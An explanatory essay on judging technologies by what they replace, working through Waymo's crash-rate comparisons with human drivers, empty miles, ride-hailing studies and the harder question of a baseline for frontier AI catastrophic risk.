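# What self-driving cars replace, what frontier AI models replace, and how prevented catastrophes enter the risk comparison

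## What does it mean to judge a technology by what it replaces?

Safety analysts often judge a new technology by comparing its harm with the harm of whatever it replaces. Self-driving cars are the standard example. A driverless taxi takes over a trip that a person would otherwise have driven, and governments have recorded for decades how often human drivers kill and injure people. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, a 2026 opinion piece, calls the human driver "the control group." The taxi counts as an improvement if its safety record is better than the human driver's, even if it isn't perfect.

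This argument is harder to make about frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Some people fear that such models could help cause a catastrophe, but releasing one does not shut down another activity that was already causing catastrophes at a known rate. A frontier model may replace things such as search engines or rival models, but none of these is as clear a point of comparison as the human driver is for self-driving cars.

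Catastrophic risk is the risk of an event, such as a severe pandemic or a nuclear war, that kills people or wrecks their lives on a scale far beyond ordinary accidents. Existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be catastrophic, but not existential if the survivors recovered.

### The subtraction

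The net risk change from a technology is the harm expected with it minus the harm expected without it. The situation without it is the baseline. In the simplest case, called substitution, the baseline is an older activity that the new technology replaces, so the older activity's harm no longer occurs.

**Net change = (new rate × new exposure) − (old rate × old exposure)**

Exposure is the amount of the activity, such as miles driven, and the rate is the harm per unit of activity. The old exposure includes only the activity that disappears.

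In an invented city, people drive 100 million miles a year and have 4 serious crashes per million miles, or 400 crashes in total. Driverless taxis then replace all of that driving and have 3 serious crashes per million miles. But rides are cheap and nobody has to park, so total travel grows to 150 million miles a year, and serious crashes rise to 450.

Net change = (3 × 150) − (4 × 100) = 450 − 400 = +50 crashes a year

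The city has more crashes even though every mile has become safer. Total crashes fall only if miles travelled grow by a smaller factor than the crash rate shrinks. Here the rate shrinks by a factor of 4/3, so the total returns to its original level at about 133 million miles. If the taxis cut the rate by 80 per cent, travel would have to grow fivefold before that happened. Esty's *What's the Risk in Risk?* describes a precedent for this kind of growth, in which American fuel-economy rules made cars cheaper to run and so gave people a reason to drive more.

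If a technology displaces nothing, the old exposure is zero, so the second bracket is zero and all of the technology's harm counts as an addition. Anyone who wants to defend a frontier model the way people defend driverless taxis therefore has to say what goes in the second bracket.

Identifying what a technology replaces takes some care even in familiar cases. Workers who clean up hazardous waste sometimes get hurt, but they would otherwise have held other jobs with dangers of their own. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, a 1998 article on harm caused by protective measures, Wiener points out that the clean-up therefore adds only the difference between the injuries workers suffer there and those they would have suffered in other jobs.

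A baseline can also be a hazard instead of an activity. Solar radiation modification, the proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, would be compared with unmodified climate change, since it would not replace an older way of reflecting sunlight. SRM360, a website on the subject, describes a simple analysis as a comparison of climate change with and without the technology, all else equal. The claim that advanced AI would prevent other catastrophes also takes a hazard as its baseline. SRM360 adds that a more thorough analysis would consider the technology as part of a portfolio that includes cutting emissions and adapting to warming. I think this matters for any technology, because an option can beat the baseline without being the best one available.

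### How much harm human driving does

For cars, the second bracket is large and well documented. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, projects 36,640 deaths on American roads in 2025 in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). That is about 100 a day, and 6.7 per cent fewer than the 39,254 deaths of 2024. The rate was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, or one death for roughly every 91 million miles. For the first quarter of 2026, NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* gives 7,770 deaths, 4.3 per cent fewer than in the same months of 2025.

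The same series contains a slight real example of what happened in the invented city. Between 2019 and 2025 the death rate fell from 1.11 to 1.10 per 100 million miles, yet deaths rose from 36,355 to 36,640 because Americans drove more. The changes are small and the 2025 figures are projections, so this is weak evidence. The death rate and the distance driven moved in opposite directions more clearly in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. The rate rose by about a fifth, to 1.34, while deaths rose by only 7.3 per cent, which implies that people drove about 11 per cent less.

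The death rate for human drivers depends on the year, the place and which drivers are counted. The national rate fell by a fifth between 2021 and 2025, and projected state rates for 2025 range from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. The average also includes drunk and drowsy drivers. *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (Brookings, 2024) cites an estimate by Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University that unimpaired drivers go perhaps 200 million miles between deaths. Driverless cars that averaged one death per 150 million miles would be safer than the average American driver but, by that estimate, less safe than an unimpaired one.

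The fact that an old technology does great harm doesn't show that its replacement will do little. A 2015 NHTSA study attributed 94 per cent of traffic deaths to humans rather than to vehicles or the environment. Brookings calls it a mistake in logic to conclude, as readers easily do, that automation would prevent that share of deaths, because a driver that never gets drunk can still be unsafe. Software makes errors of its own, and someone has to measure how often. In 2024, Brookings concluded that the safety advantage of self-driving cars was still unproven. A larger body of evidence has since come from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, whose cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than the human benchmark.

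### Four conditions

The subtraction gives a trustworthy answer only under certain conditions, and driverless taxis come much closer to meeting them than frontier models do.

**The old activity really stops.** If the taxis' 150 million miles in the invented city displace only 60 million miles of human driving, because many passengers used to take the bus or stay at home, the taxis add 450 crashes a year and prevent 240. That is a net increase of 210, although the taxis are exactly as safe as before. Governments can also misjudge what replaces what on a national scale. *Risk-risk tradeoffs* (Lofstedt and Schlag, 2016) describes Sweden's closure of a nuclear reactor at Barsebäck in 1999. The government had hoped that renewable energy and conservation would make up for the lost electricity, about 4 terawatt-hours, but they made up for only 1 to 1.5. Most of the replacement came from coal, much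 of it burned in Denmark.

**The harms are of the same kind.** Crash deaths caused can be subtracted directly from crash deaths avoided. To compare a crash death with a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic, analysts must first decide how much weight to give each. They can do this, and often have to, but the result then depends on the weights as well as the counts.

**Somebody can measure both rates.** After the outbreak of mad cow disease, regulators in England worried that reusable instruments for removing tonsils might spread the human form of the disease, so they switched hospitals to single-use ones. Lofstedt and Schlag report several hundred cases of excess bleeding and one death before the regulators reversed the decision, less than a year later. The bleeding cases could be counted, but the infections that the new instruments were meant to prevent remained a theoretical possibility.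 The reversal may have been right, but a risk isn't zero just because nobody has counted it, and comparing a measured harm with an unmeasured one can go wrong in either direction. Catastrophes from advanced AI have no record from which to compute a rate, so the first bracket has to hold an estimate.

**The new technology adds no larger harm of another kind.** Esty reports that John Graham, then at Harvard, concluded that the fuel-economy rules led manufacturers to build smaller cars, which exposed people to a higher risk of injury and death in crashes. An analyst who counted only fuel and exhaust would have missed that risk. I find this condition the hardest to set aside for frontier models. A model could reduce some everyday harm each time somebody uses it and still carry a small chance of a disaster that outweighs all of those gains.

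### Offsets, substitutions, transfers and transformations

The search for harms that the first calculation left out has its own literature, mostly about regulation. Whipple had already observed in 1985, in Whipple, in *Redistributing Risk*

A safety rule can shift risk from one technology to another, or from one group of people to another. In *Risk vs. Risk*, Graham and Wiener (1995) turned these two kinds of shift into a classification. The target risk is the danger that a measure aims to reduce, and a countervailing risk is a new danger that the measure creates. They sort countervailing risks by whether the harm is the same type as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people.

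| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| **Same type of harm** | Risk offset | Risk transfer |
| **Different type of harm** | Risk substitution | Risk transformation |

In this table, "risk substitution" means something narrower than replacing one activity with another. A driverless taxi that replaces a human driver is a substitution in the broader sense, but if its software causes a crash that injures a passenger, the new harm is a risk offset.

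Airbags fit two of the boxes. Wiener gives official American figures from 1997, when driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers. That is an offset, because the old danger and the new one were both death on the road, and drivers faced both. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. That is a transfer to the extent that the people saved were adults. Total deaths fell in both seats, but the net figure of 132 lives saved on the passenger side doesn't show that the airbags killed children while protecting other people.

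Taking aspirin is an everyday example of risk substitution, since it may relieve a headache but upset the stomach. Police chases are an example of risk transformation, since officers pursue a suspect to prevent further crimes, but the pursuit may end with a car hitting a bystander. Wiener cites a newspaper's count of 8,074 chases in California in 1994, of which 1,983 ended in collisions. Thirty-nine people died, 12 of them innocent bystanders. He offers such examples to show how common countervailing risks are and does not vouch for each one.

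Real cases can be hard to label. Lofstedt and Schlag call the Barsebäck closure a risk transfer, but carbon dioxide and acid rain from coal are a different type of harm from a reactor accident, which would put much of the case under transformation. Driverless cars belong mostly in the top row of the table, because they replace some crash injuries with others. An AI model that made pandemics less likely and some new kind of disaster more likely would belong in the bottom row, unless the analyst counted only an outcome that either disaster could cause, such as human extinction.

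Some critics of this approach, as Lofstedt and Schlag recount, argued that many of the supposed tradeoffs lacked data. Graham and Wiener replied that the critics had chosen and characterised their cases badly. I think Rascoff and Revesz raise a more damaging objection in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*. They argue that analysts look for the harmful side effects of a rule and ignore the helpful ones. For instance, stricter limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust reduced deaths from carbon monoxide accidents and suicides as well as air pollution. Lofstedt and Schlag agree that there is some truth in this, but note that the approach's main proponents have repeatedly called for counting side benefits too.

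A net figure has to include both harms and side benefits. For frontier models the side benefits could matter a great deal, because they would include preventing a pandemic or a war. Counting such a benefit would require the same kind of evidence as counting a harm, namely an estimate of how likely the catastrophe would be without AI and some reason to think that AI would make it less likely.

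## How much harm does a self-driving car avoid on the miles it drives?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company estimates that they had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone, and 95 per cent fewer that seriously injured or killed someone, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. An outside study supports the general finding, but the record is too short to show whether the cars kill fewer people. The record also covers only one company's cars, on city streets without snow.

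### How Waymo builds the comparison

The comparison needs crash counts and miles driven for both Waymo and human drivers. Waymo counts its own miles, and its *Safety Impact* page lists 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

Waymo's crash data come from reports that NHTSA has required from operators of automated cars since 2021. Operators must report every crash in which an airbag deploys or somebody alleges an injury. Waymo counts these crashes regardless of who caused them, and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside its car.

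The comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police records of human crashes also omit vehicles that nothing touched. This rule can leave out serious crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo that stopped in the right lane of a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. A human driver who stopped there would not have been counted either, so the rule treats Waymos and human drivers alike, but both totals miss some harm.

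To calculate the human crash rate, Waymo uses police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties, including only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It then counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo's mileage covers only its own cars, so its crash rate should be compared with the second figure. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

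NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.8, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 per cent lower. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer in those comparisons.

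The last step adjusts for where the taxis drive. Suppose human drivers in a city have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. They do 20 per cent of their driving downtown, while the taxis do 70 per cent of theirs there.

City-wide human rate = (0.2 × 6) + (0.8 × 2) = 2.8

Human rate on the taxis' streets = (0.7 × 6) + (0.3 × 2) = 4.8

A taxi fleet with 3.5 crashes per million miles would look worse than human drivers on the first benchmark and better on the second. Waymo does the same calculation over many small areas of each city. Crashes are more frequent late at night, but Waymo can't yet adjust for time of day because the figures for human mileage are annual averages.

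### The record through June 2026

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Fewer crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 55 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 357 |

The figure of 55 fewer serious crashes comes from multiplying the human crash rate by Waymo's mileage and subtracting the crashes Waymo had. At 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about 57 over 271.3 million miles, or 58 with the unrounded rate. Waymo had about 3. The city figures imply that one of these was in Phoenix and two in San Francisco.

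A count of 3 is small enough that luck could have lowered it. Waymo puts error bars on its rates with an exact Poisson interval, a standard method for counts of rare events. Under that method, a count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. Even 8.8 would be 85 per cent below 58, so the reduction is very unlikely to be chance, but the 95 per cent figure could change a lot.

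As of late November 2026, Waymo had published no later figures. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reports that a crash involving two Waymo cars on 16 November left one person with life-threatening injuries. Because Waymo counts vehicles, this crash could add two to its total of three if both cars were driverless and made contact with something.

The reduction in injury crashes varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes, compared with a benchmark of 404. For rear-end crashes the figures were 88 and 169, a reduction of only 48 per cent. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes. Other drivers seem to cause most of them, and a cautious driver has less control over the car behind than over running a red light. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that involved an injury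 or an airbag deployment, and 48 of them began when another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind.

### Checks on Waymo's figures

The fullest peer-reviewed version of the analysis is Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covers 56.7 million miles through January 2025 and sorts crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was again at intersections, where injury crashes were 96 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 87 to 99 per cent. None of the 11 types showed a statistically significant increase. The research is Waymo's own, and one co-author, Trent Victor, is the company's director of safety research. Waymo also supplied the mileage, which peer reviewers don't normally audit.

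The reduction in injury crashes has stayed about the same as the cars have driven more miles. An earlier paper from the same group, which *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises, found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The reduction is now 82 per cent over 38 times that distance.

The best outside check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent non-profit organisation. Waymo accounts for unreported crashes by adding them to the human total. IIHS instead removed from the automated cars' total the crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported. Its researchers read the reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024, involving several companies, and judged that only 22 per cent would have been reported to the police. They counted any crash in which an airbag deployed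 as reportable, but not a crash in which somebody complained of pain and left the scene.

That left 64 crashes by driverless Waymos in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower, almost exactly the company's own figure. IIHS also found that Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and that other vehicles hit them 40 per cent less often (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This is evidence against the suspicion that Waymos' cautious braking gets them hit more.

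Waymo's results varied by city. Its overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to police. IIHS had to rely on the companies' crash reports and Waymo's voluntary mileage figures, so its study is a better check on Waymo's analysis than on Waymo's raw data.

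In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues compared liability claims against Waymo over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. The human data came from Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, and covered more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. A liability claim is a demand that one party pay for harm to another, so claims are better evidence of who was responsible than crash counts are.

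Human Progress, a website, quotes the counts:

| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% |

Both injury claims were still open. Waymo and Swiss Re did the study together, and three of the six authors also worked on the peer-reviewed crash study. Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream* calls the arrangement a "non-paid partnership", so Waymo apparently did not pay for the result.

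### Which human drivers should the cars be compared with?

Waymo's benchmark includes everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on the relevant roads, including drunk drivers, teenagers, people looking at their phones and people in old cars without modern safety equipment. Waymo uses this benchmark because it wants to measure its effect on the status quo. The benchmark is right for estimating the harm avoided if the taxis replace a typical sample of local driving. If they mostly replace trips by sober adults or professional drivers, it overstates the harm avoided.

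For Waymo's advantage to disappear, the drivers it replaces would have to be about 5.6 times safer than average for injury crashes (3.77 ÷ 0.67) and about 19 times safer for serious crashes. Because there were few serious crashes, the second figure could be as low as 7.

**An attentive driver.** Waymo studies how well its software avoids collisions by comparing it with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and has "eyes on the conflict". It can't calculate a real crash rate for such drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and paying attention. Koopman estimates that unimpaired drivers go about 200 million miles between deaths, which would make them roughly twice as safe as the average driver. If the same ratio held for injuries, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 64 per cent lower than theirs. That assumption is very uncertain, since alcohol may play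 a larger part in deaths than in minor injuries.

The insurance study also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo (2024) reports 86 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims for its cars than for these, so having newer cars explains little of the gap between Waymo and human drivers.

**A professional driver** is the hardest comparison for a self-driving car, and perhaps the most relevant for a robotaxi, since many of its passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi or Uber. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, a 2026 report from a New York group that campaigns to reduce driving, puts the rate of serious or fatal crashes for the city's for-hire vehicles at one-fourteenth of the rate for its average vehicle. It concludes that Waymo has fewer injury crashes overall than the for-hire fleet but a significantly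 higher rate of serious ones.

The comparator is sensible, but the claim about serious crashes is weaker than it sounds. Waymo's New York permit allowed only testing with a safety driver, so its driverless record comes from other cities with different streets and speeds. Even if the two ratios were comparable, Waymo's serious-crash rate is about one-nineteenth of its own benchmark, which is slightly better than one-fourteenth. But that estimate is based on only three crashes, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from one-seventh to less than one-ninetieth. The data can't show which fleet is safer in serious crashes, and Open Plans accepts that Waymo has driven too few miles to show that it is safer than for-hire drivers.

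Waymo agrees that a comparison with taxi and ride-hail drivers could be informative, but says it hasn't made one because no public source gives both crashes and mileage for these drivers across a wide range of outcomes. Partial data do exist. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human Uber drivers, using mileage that companies had filed with a California regulator. But Waymo had then reported only about a million driverless miles there, far too few to draw conclusions about serious injuries. Open Plans wants regulators to require the comparison before they license a robotaxi company, which would give the companies a reason to find the data.

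### Why nobody knows the death rate

Americans die on the roads at a rate of about one death per 91 million miles. If a self-driving fleet had the same death rate, its chance of having no deaths in *m* million miles would be e^(−*m*/91), which falls to 5 per cent at about 272 million miles. Even a fleet with no deaths therefore has to drive about that far before anyone can be reasonably confident that its death rate is below the national average.

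Waymo has now driven almost exactly that distance, but its cars have been in fatal crashes. Once deaths occur, the distance needed depends on how much safer the fleet really is. The figures below show how far a fleet would have to drive before the 95 per cent error bars excluded the national average, assuming deaths occur exactly as often as the true rate predicts.

| True death rate compared with human drivers | Deaths in the fleet | Deaths expected from human drivers | Miles needed |
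|---|---|---|---|
| 80% lower | 2 | 10 | 0.9 billion |
| 50% lower | 8 | 16 | 1.5 billion |
| 20% lower | 77 | 96 | 9 billion |

These figures fit the published estimates. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, cites a 2016 RAND study that put the distance at hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, and an estimate by Koopman of around 2 billion for Waymo. Waymo's fleet had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so it added about 100 million in the next six months. At that pace it would reach 1.5 billion in about six more years, or sooner if the fleet grows.

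Zipper also reports a simple calculation by Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley. Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, or one per 64 million, while American drivers averaged around 80 million miles per death. On these numbers Waymo looked worse than human drivers, although it was not directly responsible for either crash. In one of them, in September 2025, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind, fell into the road and was struck by another car, according to the Arizona news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*.

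The calculation has two problems. First, it rests on two crashes, which are compatible with a true rate anywhere between one per 18 million miles and one per 520 million. Second, it compares fatal crashes involving a Waymo, per mile, with deaths per mile driven by everyone. When two human drivers collide and one dies, the national figures record one death, but two vehicles were in a fatal crash. If there are more than about 1.3 vehicles in fatal crashes for each death, the result of Raifman's comparison reverses.

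Later data have weakened it further. Waymo's category of serious crashes, which includes fatal ones, contained only about three crashes through June 2026. Its cars had therefore been in two or three fatal crashes by then, or one for every 90 to 136 million miles, assuming no fatal crash is missing from the data. Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and marks it "unknown" if it can't get one in time, which lends some support to Zipper's complaint that data in this category are more likely to be incomplete.

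The large fall in serious injuries is encouraging evidence that deaths would fall too, since a car that avoids serious crashes should avoid many fatal ones. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. But the company was testing its own software, and real deaths could follow a different pattern. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's transport technology centre, suggested to Zipper that robotaxi crashes might be deadlier because fewer passengers wear seat belts.

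### Freeways, snow and other companies

Waymo's comparison covers surface streets only. The company had driven few freeway miles, and in May 2026 it paused freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites. None of the cities in the data has much snow, so the data can't show how the cars would perform in a snowy winter.

We also can't infer much about Waymo's competitors from its record. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. IIHS found 50 crashes serious enough to report to police involving cars from Cruise, a General Motors company that has since closed, and 10 involving cars from Amazon's Zoox, but nobody can turn those counts into crash rates without mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that report, which doesn't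 require mileage but can't show how often a company's cars crash.

Safety appears to differ widely between companies. Chen and Shladover found a higher crash rate for Cruise's driverless cars than for Waymo's in San Francisco. In October 2023 a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and dragged her 20 feet as it pulled over to the kerb. California regulators later fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the crash.

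### Zipper's case and the later data

Zipper concluded in January 2026 that nobody knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver. Besides the lack of data on deaths, he made three main arguments.

Liu said he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis. The IIHS study, published six months later, largely resolves this objection for crashes that injure people, although Waymo still supplies the mileage data. Liu also wanted controlled experiments that account for weather and road conditions, which IIHS did not run.

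He also objected that Waymo drives mostly on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. That would be a serious problem in a comparison with all American driving, but Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive. This removes much of the difference, though perhaps not all of it.

The third argument was that Waymo keeps changing its software, so data from older miles may not reflect how safe the current cars are. As a rough check, Waymo's injury rate in Phoenix was 0.58 per million miles through December 2025 and 0.56 through June 2026, which implies a rate of about 0.5 for the miles driven in between. The newer software was at least no worse, though a bad update could quickly change that.

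Zipper also cites Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's robotics centre and has noted that remote human helpers could affect estimates of how safe the cars are. An estimate of how much harm the taxis cause should include the helpers' effect, because they are part of the service that replaces the human driver. Their role matters more for predicting whether a much larger fleet with fewer helpers per car would have the same safety record.

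Zipper's conclusion is now too sceptical about injury crashes on the streets where Waymo operates, and the evidence against it was already strong when he wrote. His conclusion still holds for deaths, freeways and other companies' cars. He also argued that robotaxis could add so much driving that total deaths would not fall even if each mile became safer, and a lower crash rate does not rule that out.

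## Does a lower crash rate reduce total harm?

A driverless taxi reduces total harm only if its miles replace more dangerous ones. Waymo calculated its figure of 841 fewer injury crashes as if every Waymo mile had replaced a human-driven mile. But a taxi drives many of its miles empty, and some of its passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a train or stayed at home.

### Empty miles

Waymo has to report its California mileage to the state's Public Utilities Commission, split into miles spent waiting or repositioning, driving to a pick-up, and carrying a passenger. *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) adds up these reports from August 2023 to December 2025. They cover 86.3 million miles and 13.8 million trips, and only 53.6 per cent of the miles were driven with a passenger. That averages about 3.4 miles with a passenger and 2.9 miles without one per trip.

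The passenger share was 36 per cent in the first month and has stayed between 55 and 57 per cent since mid-2025. Human ride-hail drivers may do little better. Abdelhalim cites an estimate that they drive more than 40 per cent of their miles without a fare.

Dividing Waymo's injury crash rate by its passenger share gives the number of crashes for each million miles that somebody actually wanted to travel.

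0.67 ÷ 0.54 = 1.24 injury crashes per million passenger-carrying miles

People who drive themselves have almost no empty miles, so the human rate stays at 3.77, and Waymo's advantage over a private car falls from 82 per cent to about 67 per cent. This assumes that California's share of passenger-carrying miles holds in Waymo's other cities and in the first half of 2026, that each passenger-carrying mile replaces one mile of private driving, and that the people who stop driving were average drivers for those streets. The exact share matters little, since a share of 56 per cent would give a 68 per cent reduction.

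Empty cars probably injure fewer people per mile, because nobody is inside to be hurt. Empty miles therefore lower Waymo's injury rate per mile without making any passenger's trip safer. Dividing the rate by the share of miles driven with passengers corrects for this, and the calculation doesn't assume that empty miles are as dangerous as the others.

Empty miles matter more for deaths, and nobody knows Waymo's death rate. If its cars had half the human death rate per mile, replacing private cars with them would cut deaths by only about 7 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 0.93). If their death rate were only 40 per cent lower, deaths would rise.

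### What the passengers would have done otherwise

The table applies the same method to other kinds of trip. All figures are injury crashes per million passenger-carrying miles.

| Without Waymo, the passengers would have | Crashes removed | Crashes added by Waymo | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken ordinary ride-hail, with 40% of miles empty | 6.28 | 1.24 | −5.04 |
| Driven their own cars | 3.77 | 1.24 | −2.53 |
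| Taken a train that runs anyway | about 0 | 1.24 | +1.24 |
| Stayed at home | 0 | 1.24 | +1.24 |

Replacing ride-hail saves the most because it also removes the human driver's empty miles. The first row is based on the assumption that ride-hail drivers crash as often as average drivers. If they crashed half as often, the saving would shrink to 1.90, still a 60 per cent reduction.

Taxi trips that replace walking don't fit in the table. Somebody who takes a taxi instead of walking no longer risks being hit as a pedestrian, but the benchmark for cars doesn't measure that risk. The switch could raise or lower total harm.

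A whole fleet's effect on total harm depends on its mix of trips. The evidence here includes no survey of Waymo's passengers, so this section uses ride-hailing as a proxy. *The Cost of Convenience* (Barrios, Hochberg and Yi, 2020) cites a University of California, Davis, survey of more than 4,000 people in seven large metropolitan areas. Only 39 per cent said that without ride-hailing they would have driven, shared a car or taken a taxi. The others would have gone by rail, cycled, walked or not travelled.

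If the same were true of Waymo's passenger miles, every million of them would remove 0.39 × 3.77 = 1.47 injury crashes and add 1.24, a net reduction of roughly 15 per cent. Over its whole record, Waymo would have prevented about 30 crashes instead of 841. If every passenger had given up a private car, it would have prevented about 370.

The figure of 30 is an illustration and is probably too low, because it leaves out the empty miles taxis drive and the injuries that walkers and cyclists avoid thanks to Waymo. But the crash rate is the same across the whole range from 30 to 841. The range comes entirely from different assumptions about what the passengers would have done otherwise.

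Total injury crashes would stay the same if Waymo drove about 5.6 miles for every mile of human driving it displaced (3.77 ÷ 0.67). Only 54 per cent of Waymo's miles carry passengers, so that is about three miles with passengers per displaced mile. At least a third of the miles with passengers must therefore replace average human driving to keep injury crashes from rising. Barrios and colleagues cite a report that ride-hail companies in New York added 2.8 miles for each mile of personal driving they removed. At that ratio, Waymo would have half as many injury crashes as the driving it displaced.

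These calculations all assume an average driver, but some drivers are far more dangerous than others. Marginal Revolution's *Uber and Traffic Fatalities* (2023) cites an estimate by economists Levitt and Porter that legally drunk drivers pose 13 times the risk of sober ones. A taxi that replaces one mile of drunk driving may therefore prevent as much harm as one that replaces 13 miles of sober driving. Late-night trips home from bars could account for a much larger share of the harm prevented than of the miles driven.

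### What happened when ride-hailing arrived

Uber and Lyft offer a similar service with human drivers, so their effect on road deaths is the nearest precedent. Economists disagree about whether the companies increased or reduced those deaths.

Barrios and colleagues compared traffic deaths before and after ride-hailing reached each American city, allowing for the city's existing trend. Deaths rose by about 3 per cent, and drunk-driving deaths did not fall. Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists rose by a similar proportion, so the harm extended to people who were not using the service. Driving on main roads, traffic delays and new car registrations also increased. The rise in fatal crashes was concentrated in cities where more people had used public transport, as we would expect if passengers were switching from trains and buses to cars.

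Anderson and Davis (2021), in *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities*, found the opposite, that fatal crashes became less likely where Uber ridership grew more. They used monthly trip data that Uber provided for neighbourhoods of about 4,000 people. They estimated that Uber saved 494 lives in 2019, reducing total traffic deaths by 4.0 per cent, and that it cut alcohol-related deaths by 6.1 per cent. The abstract of a later version, reproduced on Marginal Revolution, puts the reduction in total deaths at 5.4 per cent in areas where ride-hailing operates.

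Much of the disagreement seems to come from how researchers measured ride-hailing. Studies that use only Uber's arrival date treat a city with a handful of trips in the first month the same as that city years later, when thousands of people use the service every night. According to Morrison (2022), the first peer-reviewed study recorded only whether Uber was present in each of 100 large counties each month. It found no association with deaths. Anderson and Davis show that Uber's presence explains less than 3 per cent of the variation in how much people used it. When they tried the arrival-date method, they got eight estimates, some positive and some negative, and none statistically significant.

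This explains why studies of arrival dates are unreliable, but it doesn't fully explain why Barrios and colleagues found an increase. They also measured use by the number of Google searches for terms such as "Uber" and "Lyft", and again found more deaths where there were more searches. Searches are a crude measure of rides, though. Uber left New York and Seattle out of the data behind the other study. If ride-hailing does most harm in large cities with good public transport, leaving out New York could make ride-hailing look safer.

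The timing of the deaths supports Anderson and Davis. They found the reduction at night and at weekends, when more people drive drunk, and almost no effect between 8 am and 5 pm. If the extra traffic had killed many people, daytime deaths should have risen. They also checked whether neighbourhoods where Uber later became popular had already been getting safer before it existed, and mostly found that they had not. Their evidence is better than a comparison based on when Uber arrived, although their result for all deaths is somewhat less robust than the one for drunk driving, and Uber's staff decided which data to release.

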